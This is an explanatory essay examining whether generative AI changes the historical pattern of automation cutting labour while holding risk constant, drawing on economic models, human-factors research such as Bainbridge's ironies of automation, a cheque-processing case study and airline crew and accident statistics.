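# Automation, Human Labour and Risk: Does Generative AI Change the Historical Pattern?

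## The claim and how to test it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standards, defines it as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Power looms, autopilots and payroll programs all fit this definition. Automation raises questions about labour (how much human work remains) and risk (how often the work goes wrong, and what harm that does, once fewer people do it).

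In a common account of automation, machines took over the ordinary cases while people supervised and handled the unusual ones, and the work came to need fewer hours but carried about as much risk as before. Some writers argue that generative AI, software that produces new text, code, images or actions from a request, departs from this pattern. Someone has to check what the software produces, and a person is still responsible for the result.

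Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formal version of the argument. They argue that machines could historically take over only routine work that someone had codified, but that with autonomous AI systems the limit becomes the human capacity to verify output and take responsibility for it. They expect firms to drift towards an arrangement in which a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans underwrites outcomes". The model is theoretical, and its historical remark concerns which tasks machines could take over. Whether risk stayed constant as they did so needs separate evidence.

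The claim has two parts. The first is that past automation reduced the human work needed for a given output and left the risk of that work roughly constant. The second is that generative AI does not do both. This may be true because the human work does not shrink, or because it shrinks but the risk grows. Two people can therefore agree that generative AI breaks the historical pattern but disagree about whether it saves labour.

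### Terms

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task can be easy for people and still be nonroutine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but both counted as nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could fully state the rules.

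An exception is a case that the machine cannot handle and passes to a person. The related management idea predates computers. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor described a manager swamped by letters and reports that he felt he had to initial. Taylor's "exception principle" would give that manager only condensed summaries, in which an assistant had already pointed out both very good and very bad departures from past averages or standards. Supervision by exception means that people look only at the cases that a system, an alarm or a rule has flagged. Under full review, a person checks every output before anyone uses it.

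Both arrangements are in use, and Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* describes one of each. IKEA supervises its customer-service bot by exception. By the summer of 2026 the bot was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it, and retrained call-centre staff take the calls it cannot resolve. Several Norwegian newspapers use full review, and an editor now reads every AI-written article summary before publication. In September 2023 the country's largest paper, VG, had published a summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had in fact posed as a Viking for a photographer.

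NIST, the US standards agency, defines *generative artificial intelligence* in its glossary as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to generate synthetic content. The definition does not require that content to be correct, which is why discussions of these systems so often mention full review.

An AI agent is a generative system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses a similar definition and adds that agents adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Agents change what people have to supervise. Antoun, in *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?*, contrasts a person who reviews text suggested by AI with one who must set the boundaries of a whole workflow, monitor it, validate the exceptions and know who is responsible.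 People may be unable to review every action in a long chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that they cannot approve each action, and recommends human decisions at defined points, along with monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems.

Supervisory load is the time and attention that people spend directing, checking and correcting a system, per case or in total. It includes the checking cost (many sources call it verification cost), which is the human time needed to decide whether an output is good enough to use. Supervision is labour, so an account of what automation saved has to include it. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recounts that when automation took over the detection of nearby air traffic, pilots' workload shifted to supervision and did not shrink.

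### Four meanings of risk

"Risk" causes most of the confusion in this debate, because writers use it for at least four quantities that can move in different directions.

One measure of risk is the error rate per case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the probability of an unwanted event as the oldest quantitative sense of the word. Here the event is an uncaught error, one that passes every check and takes effect. If a fraction e of all outputs is wrong and the checks catch a fraction c of the wrong ones, the probability of an uncaught error is p = e × (1 − c). A system that errs in 5% of cases, with checks that catch 80% of the errors, has the same p, 1%, as an unchecked system that errs in 1% of cases. The value of p alone therefore doesn't show how much human effort went into keeping it low.

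Expected loss is that chance multiplied by the harm, summed over the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this use of "risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The EU's AI Act defines risk similarly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). From here on, "risk" mainly means expected loss, as it does in the claim that risk stayed constant.

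Responsibility per person is the expected loss divided by the number of people who answer for the work, meaning those the organisation holds accountable when something goes wrong. For example, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a proposal for using agents in small and medium-sized companies, turns the clerk into a "process reviewer" who handles exceptions, quality and approval, and keeps accountability with human roles whatever the agent does. It also warns against making employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems.

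Legal liability determines who must pay or face a sanction under the law. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) points out that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot incur duties, so accountability rests with humans, though which humans can vary. The organisation often bears it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that a company deploying a system may be liable for harm and that its vendor may face regulatory scrutiny. An employee can therefore be held responsible for a large loss within the firm without being legally liable for it.

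All four differ from the risk of losing one's job, which economists often call "automation risk". The OECD used the term this way when it compared 21 countries and found that those with higher automation risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth up to 2019. Antoun cites an estimate that generative AI exposes one in four jobs worldwide to some degree of transformation. Neither the comparison nor the estimate measures errors, and a firm's losses could double even if it dismissed nobody.

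### The clerks and the supervisors

The quantities fit together in a short identity:

R = N × p × L

R is the expected loss over some period, N the number of cases, p the chance that a case contains an uncaught error, and L the average harm of such an error. If S people answer for the work, responsibility per person is R/S.

A hypothetical firm handles 1,000 cases a day. One case in a hundred contains an uncaught error, and each error costs $100, so R is 1,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1,000 a day. Twenty clerks do the work, and each is responsible for $50 of R. The firm then automates and keeps four supervisors. The error rate and the harm per error stay the same, so each supervisor is responsible for $250. Later the volume grows to 5,000 cases a day at the same error rate.

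| | Twenty clerks | Four supervisors | Four supervisors, higher volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per day (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of an uncaught error (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per error (L) | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss per day (R) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| People who answer for the work (S) | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Responsibility per person (R/S) | $50 | $250 | $1,250 |

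The move from clerks to supervisors is a small example of the common account of past automation. Labour fell by 80% while risk stayed constant, so responsibility per person rose fivefold. Whenever R is constant and S falls, R/S rises by the same factor. The old pattern therefore already implies that a few people will answer for what a whole department once did. That may be a good reason to worry about those people, but it does not by itself show that generative AI has changed the pattern.

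At 5,000 cases, p would have to fall from 1% to 0.2% to bring the expected loss back to $1,000. If 5% of the raw outputs are wrong, the checks would have to catch 96% of the errors instead of 80%. Under full review, four people working eight hours have just under two minutes per case at 1,000 cases and about 23 seconds at 5,000. Under supervision by exception, with 5% of cases flagged, they have 38 minutes per flagged case at the lower volume and nearly eight at the higher one, but they never see the other 95% of cases.

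R and R/S are both averages, so they don't show how losses are distributed. An expected loss of $1,000 a day may come from ten $100 errors every day or from a single million-dollar error about once in a thousand days. A small firm would survive the small errors but perhaps not the large one. Multiplying the miss rates of successive checks gives p only if the checks fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because one fire can destroy them all.

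R/S counts the people who sign the approvals, whether or not they understood what they approved. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) base their argument on this difference between signing and understanding. They compare G, the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is at or below H, the person who signs can also understand the decision. Once G exceeds H by some threshold factor, signing becomes a formality, and nobody has both the authority to decide and the capacity to know what the decision involves. If a proper check takes two minutes, the four supervisors can verify 960 cases a day, which is nearly enough for 1,000 but far too few for 5,000.

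Romanchuk and Bondar make a conceptual argument. They don't measure a threshold and hold that they don't need one. They also assume that the organisation requires individual approval of each decision. That assumption no longer holds if a firm makes someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system, which is the remedy they suggest.

### What would show a break

Since a rise in responsibility per person cannot decide the matter, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Three findings would count.

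The plainest is that total human time does not fall. The comparison has to hold output fixed, because a firm that produces five times as much may need as many people as before and still have saved labour on every case. It must also count everyone's time. In a survey of more than 2,000 American workers that Social Europe reports, 57% of managers had fixed or redone work in which a colleague leaned too heavily on AI, and a time sheet for the colleague alone would miss those hours. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) writes the full sum for a firm that requires workers to validate everything AI completes. Let the time to do all tasks by hand be 1, and let AI complete a share r of them. Human time is then

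(1 − r) + (v + h × w) × r

where v is the time for validating a unit of AI work, h the rate of hallucinations (false output that looks plausible) and w the time for reworking one. Human time falls only if v + h × w is less than 1. In the clerk example the starting figure is 160 hours a day. If the people who write the requests, check the results and repair them still need 160 hours for 1,000 cases, they have new jobs and the firm has saved nothing.

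A rise in expected loss would also show a break, whatever happens to labour, but it matters which factor rose. A higher p means that more errors get through per case, and a higher L means that the errors do more damage. Either would make the work itself riskier. A higher N raises the total while the risk per case stays the same, as in the last column of the table. This increase in harm contradicts constant total risk, but cheaper production can raise volume with any machine, so it separates generative AI from earlier automation only if earlier automation did not have the same effect.

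The remaining possible finding is that supervisory load grows with output. Under full review, the two grow in proportion, so if 1,000 cases need four supervisors, 5,000 need twenty. The firm would still use 80% less labour per case than it did with clerks, but it would have to hire in order to expand. Supervision by exception has the same problem if the share of cases flagged stays constant, because the number flagged then grows with volume. The test should therefore track whether supervisory load per case falls as the system handles more cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* envisages such a fall, with developers and deployers relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

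These measurements belong together because a firm can improve one by worsening another. Checking less cuts human time immediately but raises the expected loss, while checking everything keeps the loss down but adds hours of supervision. A study that times the workers without counting the errors that got through cannot show whether the firm has made a saving or only postponed a loss.

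## How machines took routine tasks and left people the exceptions

Economists have studied which tasks machines took over in earlier waves of automation and how that affected demand for labour. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined how well people do the tasks that remain.

### The routine-task hypothesis

A programmed machine carries out stored instructions, so somebody must first work out what it should do in every situation it will meet. Autor and colleagues trace this constraint to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which followed punched cards to weave patterns. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Computers have the same constraint but process symbols instead of thread, so they could take over calculating and record-keeping from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. This reversed a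 nineteenth-century trend, in which new technologies had sharply increased the demand for clerks because no machine could yet do their part.

Autor and colleagues hypothesize that as computers become cheaper, they replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in problem-solving and complex communication. Quick bibliographic searches, for example, improve a lawyer's research. People keep the tasks whose rules nobody can state. To explain why there are so many of these tasks, Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." But a machine can remove much of the labour in a job without doing all of it. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could not verify a signature.

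A small model shows what follows for wages and employment:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R routine labour, C computer capital and L_N nonroutine labour. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Because L_R and C are added together, computers can fully replace routine workers, and the routine wage falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour enters separately, so it becomes more valuable when routine input gets cheaper. If β is 0.5 and computing becomes 10% cheaper, the routine wage falls by 10% and the nonroutine wage rises by about 11%. Some workers then move from routine to nonroutine tasks. The economy uses more routine input than before, and computers supply all of the increase.

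To test this, Autor and colleagues needed a record of what people did at work, which wage and education statistics do not provide. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose five of these as measures of routine and nonroutine work and linked them to census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998. They expressed the results in centiles of the 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average for each kind of task was 50.

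Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 centiles and the average for routine manual tasks fell by 4.3. The average for nonroutine analytic tasks rose by 6.8 centiles, and the average for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. The timing fits the hypothesis, since both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s. The pattern across 140 industries also fits it. The model predicts that an industry whose share of routine work in 1960 was ten percentage points higher than another's ranked 19 centiles higher in computer use by 1997. The shift away from routine tasks occurred among workers at every level of education, so rising education does not explain it.

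In the paper's calculations, these changes can explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary in 1990 might have had the same title as one in 1975 but done rather different work. The evidence is limited because the dictionary sampled some occupations thinly, especially in services, and its ratings have no natural unit. Routine work in 1960 also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between industries in later computer use.

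In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people did, from a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks where people have the advantage. They find that the two effects were roughly in balance in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, and that displacement then sped up while reinstatement slowed. Total employment can therefore rise or fall in their framework, although, as in the routine-task hypothesis, an automated task needs less labour than before.

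### Common problems and rare ones

While these models divide work by type of task, Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) divides it by how often a problem comes up. Learning to solve problems is costly, so a firm does not teach everybody everything. Production workers learn the common problems and pass the rest up to an expert, who has learned the rarer ones and can help many workers. Large organisations have several layers of experts, with the rarest problems reaching the top.

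The number of workers whom one expert can serve follows from two quantities. Let a case take a worker one unit of time, let x be the share of cases passed up, and let each of these take the expert a units. Every worker then uses a × x of the expert's time per unit, and one expert can serve

1 / (a × x)

workers. If workers pass up one case in ten (x = 0.1) and the expert needs a fifth of the normal time for each (a = 0.2), the answer is 1/0.02, or 50. If x doubles, the number falls to 25. Replace the workers with a machine and the same formula describes supervision by exception, with 1/(a × x) as the number of machines, each working at a worker's pace, that one supervisor can look after.

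Exceptions can take far longer than ordinary cases. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) describes how Cabot Bank, one of the twenty largest in the United States, introduced software in 1994 that photographed cheques and read the amounts. Before the change, clerks downstairs keyed in the amounts and checked that each deposit added up. About 3% of cheques went upstairs because the account was closed or short of money, the customer had stopped the payment, the cheque looked fraudulent, or the sum was large enough that someone had to verify the signature.

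The downstairs department needed 67 workers per million cheques, while upstairs 650 people dealt with 65,000 exceptions a day. If the downstairs figure refers to a million cheques a day, as the bank's volumes suggest, each worker there processed about 15,000 cheques daily and each worker upstairs about 100 exceptions. An exception then took about 150 times as long as an ordinary cheque, and more than four times as many people worked on the 3% of cheques that were exceptions as on all the routine processing. A bank in that position could automate all its routine work and still have most of its staff.

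Cabot reduced labour on both floors. Downstairs, it needed 53 workers per million cheques, down from 67. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the amounts, and it sent images of the others to a fast typist, who passed the doubtful ones to a slower colleague with time to compare the figures with the amount in words. Upstairs, staff numbers fell from 650 to 470, but only about a third of the productivity gain came from the technology. The rest came from giving one person all the exceptions on an account. Previously, a single cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who had the power to decide. The people who remained needed 80 hours of training, and average pay for the lower-level staff rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998.

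Everyone at Cabot could see which cheques needed a person, either because the software could not read the amount or because a rule had selected them. The bank could also catch some misreadings. Its system compared the sum of the cheques in a larger deposit with the total on the deposit slip, and when they disagreed, a worker called an image balancer looked for the reason. Other errors were less likely to be found. The bank chose which signatures to verify by the size of the cheque, so a good forgery for a small sum could go through unless something else about it drew attention.

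The economic models do not account for errors that nobody notices. In the routine-task model, a computer produces routine input of the same quality as a worker's. In Garicano's model, workers know which problems they cannot solve. Suppose instead that they fail to recognise a share m of those problems and answer them wrongly. The expert then receives fewer cases and can serve 1/(a × x × (1 − m)) workers. With the earlier figures and m = 0.5, that number rises from 50 to 100. A manager who looked only at staffing would see the expert's productivity double, even though 5% of all cases received wrong answers.

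### Supervisory control

Engineers working on the remote control of machines arrived at the same division of work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the sensors and mechanical arms of underwater vehicles. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal and watches progress while a computer on the vehicle steers by its own sensors. They also described a scale of automation that people still use. Near the bottom, the computer offers the person a choice of options. Higher up, it selects one and carries it out unless the person objects, and at the top it acts by itself.

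By 1983 this kind of job had become common. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found it in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban railways, computer-aided manufacturing and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that a supervisor's decisions can have very serious consequences, and that supervisors must absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it to perform well. Garicano's formula reduces all of this to the time *a*, which assumes that the expert is always ready and handles the first exception in a year as well as the tenth in a day.

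### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, questioned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) whether people could do the job of supervising automation at all. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watched an automatic system and took over when something went wrong. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but left them whatever tasks the designers could not think how to automate. Operators could end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, with little thought given to how anyone would carry them out.

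One difficulty was that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, making the output swing around its target. An expert who has lost the skill may cause the same swings on taking over, and then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction.

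Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching cannot fully replace practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of supervisors would never have run a plant by hand.

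These weaknesses matter most when an operator has to take over. Operators usually intervene because something is wrong, and the situation may call for unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, whereas the arrangement tends to produce the opposite. The operator must also make the first decisions with very little knowledge of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to an emergency has no such period.

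Bainbridge cited experiments on staying alert for rare signals, published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

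Even an alert observer may be unable to judge what the machine does. A company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. The computer can take more factors into account, and work faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in general. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail over the computer's. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. *Ironies of Generative AI* cites a later example from a digital stock exchange, where traders who had moved from making trades to monitoring them could not keep up in real time. They began to watch at a more general level, and missed further trades while they worked out what they were seeing.

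Automatic control can also hide a fault. A controller that keeps a tank at a fixed level will respond to a leak by letting in more liquid. The level stays normal, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the inlet valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Engineers often praised people for "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually under strain. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" instead, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

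The limits on vigilance and the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators were found in experiments. The claim that a person cannot check a better decision-maker is an argument from logic, and it applies only where the checker has no independent way to tell a good result from a bad one. For example, a person who could never have calculated a route may still notice that it ends in the wrong town. *Ironies of Automation* does not estimate how often operators failed or whether plants had more accidents after automation than before.

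### Authority and responsibility

Computers that gave advice created a related difficulty. In 1985 David Woods worked at the research centre of Westinghouse, a maker of nuclear reactors. His paper that year, *Cognitive Technologies*, examined a hypothetical expert system, a program that recommends solutions to its user. The program controls the conversation, while the user supplies data and filters out bad answers. The user remains responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine.

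Woods doubted that this authority would be real. If the consequences of wrongly overruling the program would be too serious, the user may accept whatever it recommends. Or the user may reject everything it recommends, perhaps by finding reasons to consider it unreliable. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double bind. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility. With the program, they hand over the authority in practice but keep the responsibility.

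The double bind would matter less if people were good at recognising wrong answers, but Woods found that researchers knew very little about this ability. It has at least two parts. One is how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the other is how much evidence the person wants before rejecting one. A manager who demands fewer delays can change how much evidence people want without making them better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Users could solve each problem themselves and compare the answers, but then the machine would save them no work in finding a solution. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that did nearly everything but left five wires unconnected. The engineer had no idea why the program had placed the parts as it had, and had to rethink the whole design from the start. Five wires are a tiny share of the circuit, so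 x is small, but a is as large as the original job.

Woods recommended designing the person and the machine as one system and judging their joint performance. A program might direct the user's attention to relevant data, or widen the range of explanations they consider, and leave the choice to them. The person responsible for the decision then also has the authority to make it. This approach saves less labour, since the person still does much of the decision-making.

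### What more automation does to performance

Bainbridge and Woods described mechanisms that later experiments measured. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the conclusion of a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails.

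The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It distinguished four stages at which a machine can help: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, examples might be an alarm for abnormal symptoms, an automatic diagnosis, a recommended treatment and an infusion pump that delivers it. A system counted as more automated if it helped at a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. For every experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when they agree completely and −1 when they are exactly reversed.

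| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly went with better routine performance. When the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had used more of it tended to do worse. They also tended to know less about what was going on. The effect on workload was less consistent. Six experiments found that people felt less burdened with more automation, four found no difference and two found that people felt more burdened. The average effect fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

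The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared help with analysing a situation to help with choosing an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The results for the individual experiments suggest that only two of the six tested a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for design. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible. Someone who has to choose the actions keeps thinking about the situation, and is therefore better prepared to continue alone.

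A correlation between rankings shows which system did better, but not by how much. It also leaves out how often automation fails, which an estimate of risk requires. Suppose people working by hand make an uncaught error in 2% of cases. A machine reduces this to 1%, but it also breaks down in 0.1% of cases, and the supervisor misses half of those breakdowns. The total rate of uncaught errors is then about 1.05%, roughly half the manual rate. But if a missed breakdown does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the expected loss is three times as high as with manual work. If breakdowns were a tenth as frequent, the expected loss would be lower than with manual work. The lumberjack effect is therefore compatible with falling, constant or rising risk.

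Researchers also dispute whether the effect exists outside the laboratory. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with expert operators in a full-scale simulator, using data from a nuclear power plant study. A computerised system guided the operators through procedures at different degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and on one measure their awareness of the situation improved. Elsewhere Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should not expect to deduce control-room performance from general laboratory findings.

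Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in complex workplaces, but reply that the simulator study did not test their claim. The operators faced a valve that would not close, while the procedure system, the automation under study, kept working. A better aid may well help people deal with a fault in the plant, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid stops or gives wrong instructions. They add that the study did not measure routine performance, that it had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected loss of involvement. The objection about the valve is the strongest. The simulator study shows that skilled people can supervise a highly automated plant while their aids work properly, but leaves open whether they can do so when the aids are faulty.

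### Alarms, practice and displays

Much of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is about remedies, and it does not conclude that companies should stop automating. Later research on human factors has added more remedies. If these remedies work well enough, the ironies result more from bad design than from a limit on automation.

An alarm deals with the half-hour limit on attention, since nobody has to watch a quiet screen. In a large plant, alarms also direct people to the right place. They need careful design, because a wall of flashing red lights confuses the operator. Bainbridge suggested adding some automatic analysis of the alarms and, for critical events, alarms on the alarms. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and some failures develop within seconds. In such cases Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response.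 If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the company should not build the process.

Operators can preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by training on a simulator if manual control would be too dangerous or expensive. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene and so get little experience from real incidents. Practice time belongs in the supervisory load, even though it does not appear in a count of exceptions.

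Better displays can help people understand what a machine is doing. Slides on automation hosted by NASA recommend transparency as a way to reduce the problems of a high degree of automation. A transparent system shows enough of its workings to help people stay aware of the situation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no such benefit, although it had too few experiments to rule one out. It could not assess training that exposes people to failures in advance, because none of the 18 experiments used it.

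Extra checking can cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another experiment, manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, so automation helped most when people had too much to do.

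### How exceptions have to announce themselves

The remedies make exceptions easier to notice and people better able to deal with them. These are separate requirements, and the chance of an uncaught error depends on both. Let f be the share of errors that an alarm or rule flags, and d the share of flagged errors that people then correct. Under supervision by exception, the share of errors caught, c in the earlier formula for p, is f × d, so

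p = e × (1 − f × d)

If 5% of raw outputs are wrong, as before, and 80% of the errors are flagged, p would be 1% with perfect supervisors and 1.4% with supervisors who correct nine in ten of the errors they see. Training, rest and more staff can raise d, but they cannot bring p below 1%, because supervisors never see the unflagged errors.

The classic account therefore depends on people being able to tell when an exception has occurred. The economists assumed this in their models without stating it, and Bainbridge demanded that designers ensure it. A machine can signal an exception by stopping, as a loom might when a thread breaks, or by rejecting a case, as the software at Cabot Bank did when it could not read an amount. When a machine carries on and produces a wrong result, something outside it has to reveal the error. At the bank, this was the customer's total on the deposit slip, which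 did not depend on the software's reading of the cheques.

Flags also have to be selective. A firm can catch more errors by flagging every case that looks slightly odd, but this raises x, and by Garicano's formula doubling x halves the number of machines one person can supervise. If the system flags everything, people have to review every case. Machines could save labour without adding risk where the flags caught nearly all the errors and few of the correct cases, and where somebody with the skill and time to respond was available. Accident and injury records are the place to check how often factories, cockpits and offices met these conditions.

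## Whether past automation reduced labour and held risk constant

Testing the historical half of the claim requires three figures for each case: labour per unit of output, expected loss per unit (p × L in the earlier identity) and total expected loss, R. Few industries have all three. Commercial aviation comes closest, because investigators study almost every serious accident and airlines count their flights. Factories and warehouses keep injury records, which cover harm to workers but not faults in the goods. The only figures for housework are estimates of hours.

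### Airline cockpits

In the 1950s, an airliner's cockpit might hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Today it holds two pilots, so flights that once needed all five crew members now use 60% less cockpit labour.

Airliner crews grew before they shrank. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace crew size back to 1931, when most American passenger planes had a single pilot. In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The FAA dropped that rule in 1965 and instead required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could handle the workload. Jets with two-person crews soon entered service.

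Pilots' unions objected when the FAA approved another such jet, the DC-9-80, in 1980. They argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, relieve the pilots at busy moments and help if one of them collapsed. Airlines and manufacturers replied that someone with little to do would get bored and distract the others. President Reagan asked McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and two other experts to settle the matter within 120 days. The three listed 230 accidents to US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Official investigators had attributed 74 of them at least partly to the crew.

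| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. For crew-related accidents, three-person crews had the lower rate per hour, but two-person crews had the lower rate per departure. The rates imply that flights averaged about 0.9 hours with two-person crews and 1.8 with three-person crews, which favours the larger crews when accidents are counted by the hour. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. It called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable"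 and concluded that a third crew member would not make the new jets safer.

That does not prove that the third person made no difference. The two groups flew different aircraft on different routes, and none of the accident investigations had considered crew size. Some evidence suggested that the third person helped. When three-person crews reported a near collision with an aircraft they had seen in time to avoid, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave little weight to such reports because they were voluntary and unverified. Still, two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures, so a doubling of crew-related accidents would have been hard to miss.

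The longer record shows a large improvement. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations by cockpit technology.

| Generation | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
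| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, computerised navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Each rate is the generation's latest ten-year average, so the first ends around 1980 and the last two end in 2025. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of better machines from the effects of better training, regulation and air traffic control, which changed over the same decades. The rates for the third and fourth generations cover the same ten years, and the newer generation's rate is less than a third of the older one's, although its aircraft are also younger. Airbus has a commercial interest in that comparison, since its planes made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also left out that year's Air India crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the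 cause. Including the crash would raise the fourth-generation rate only slightly.

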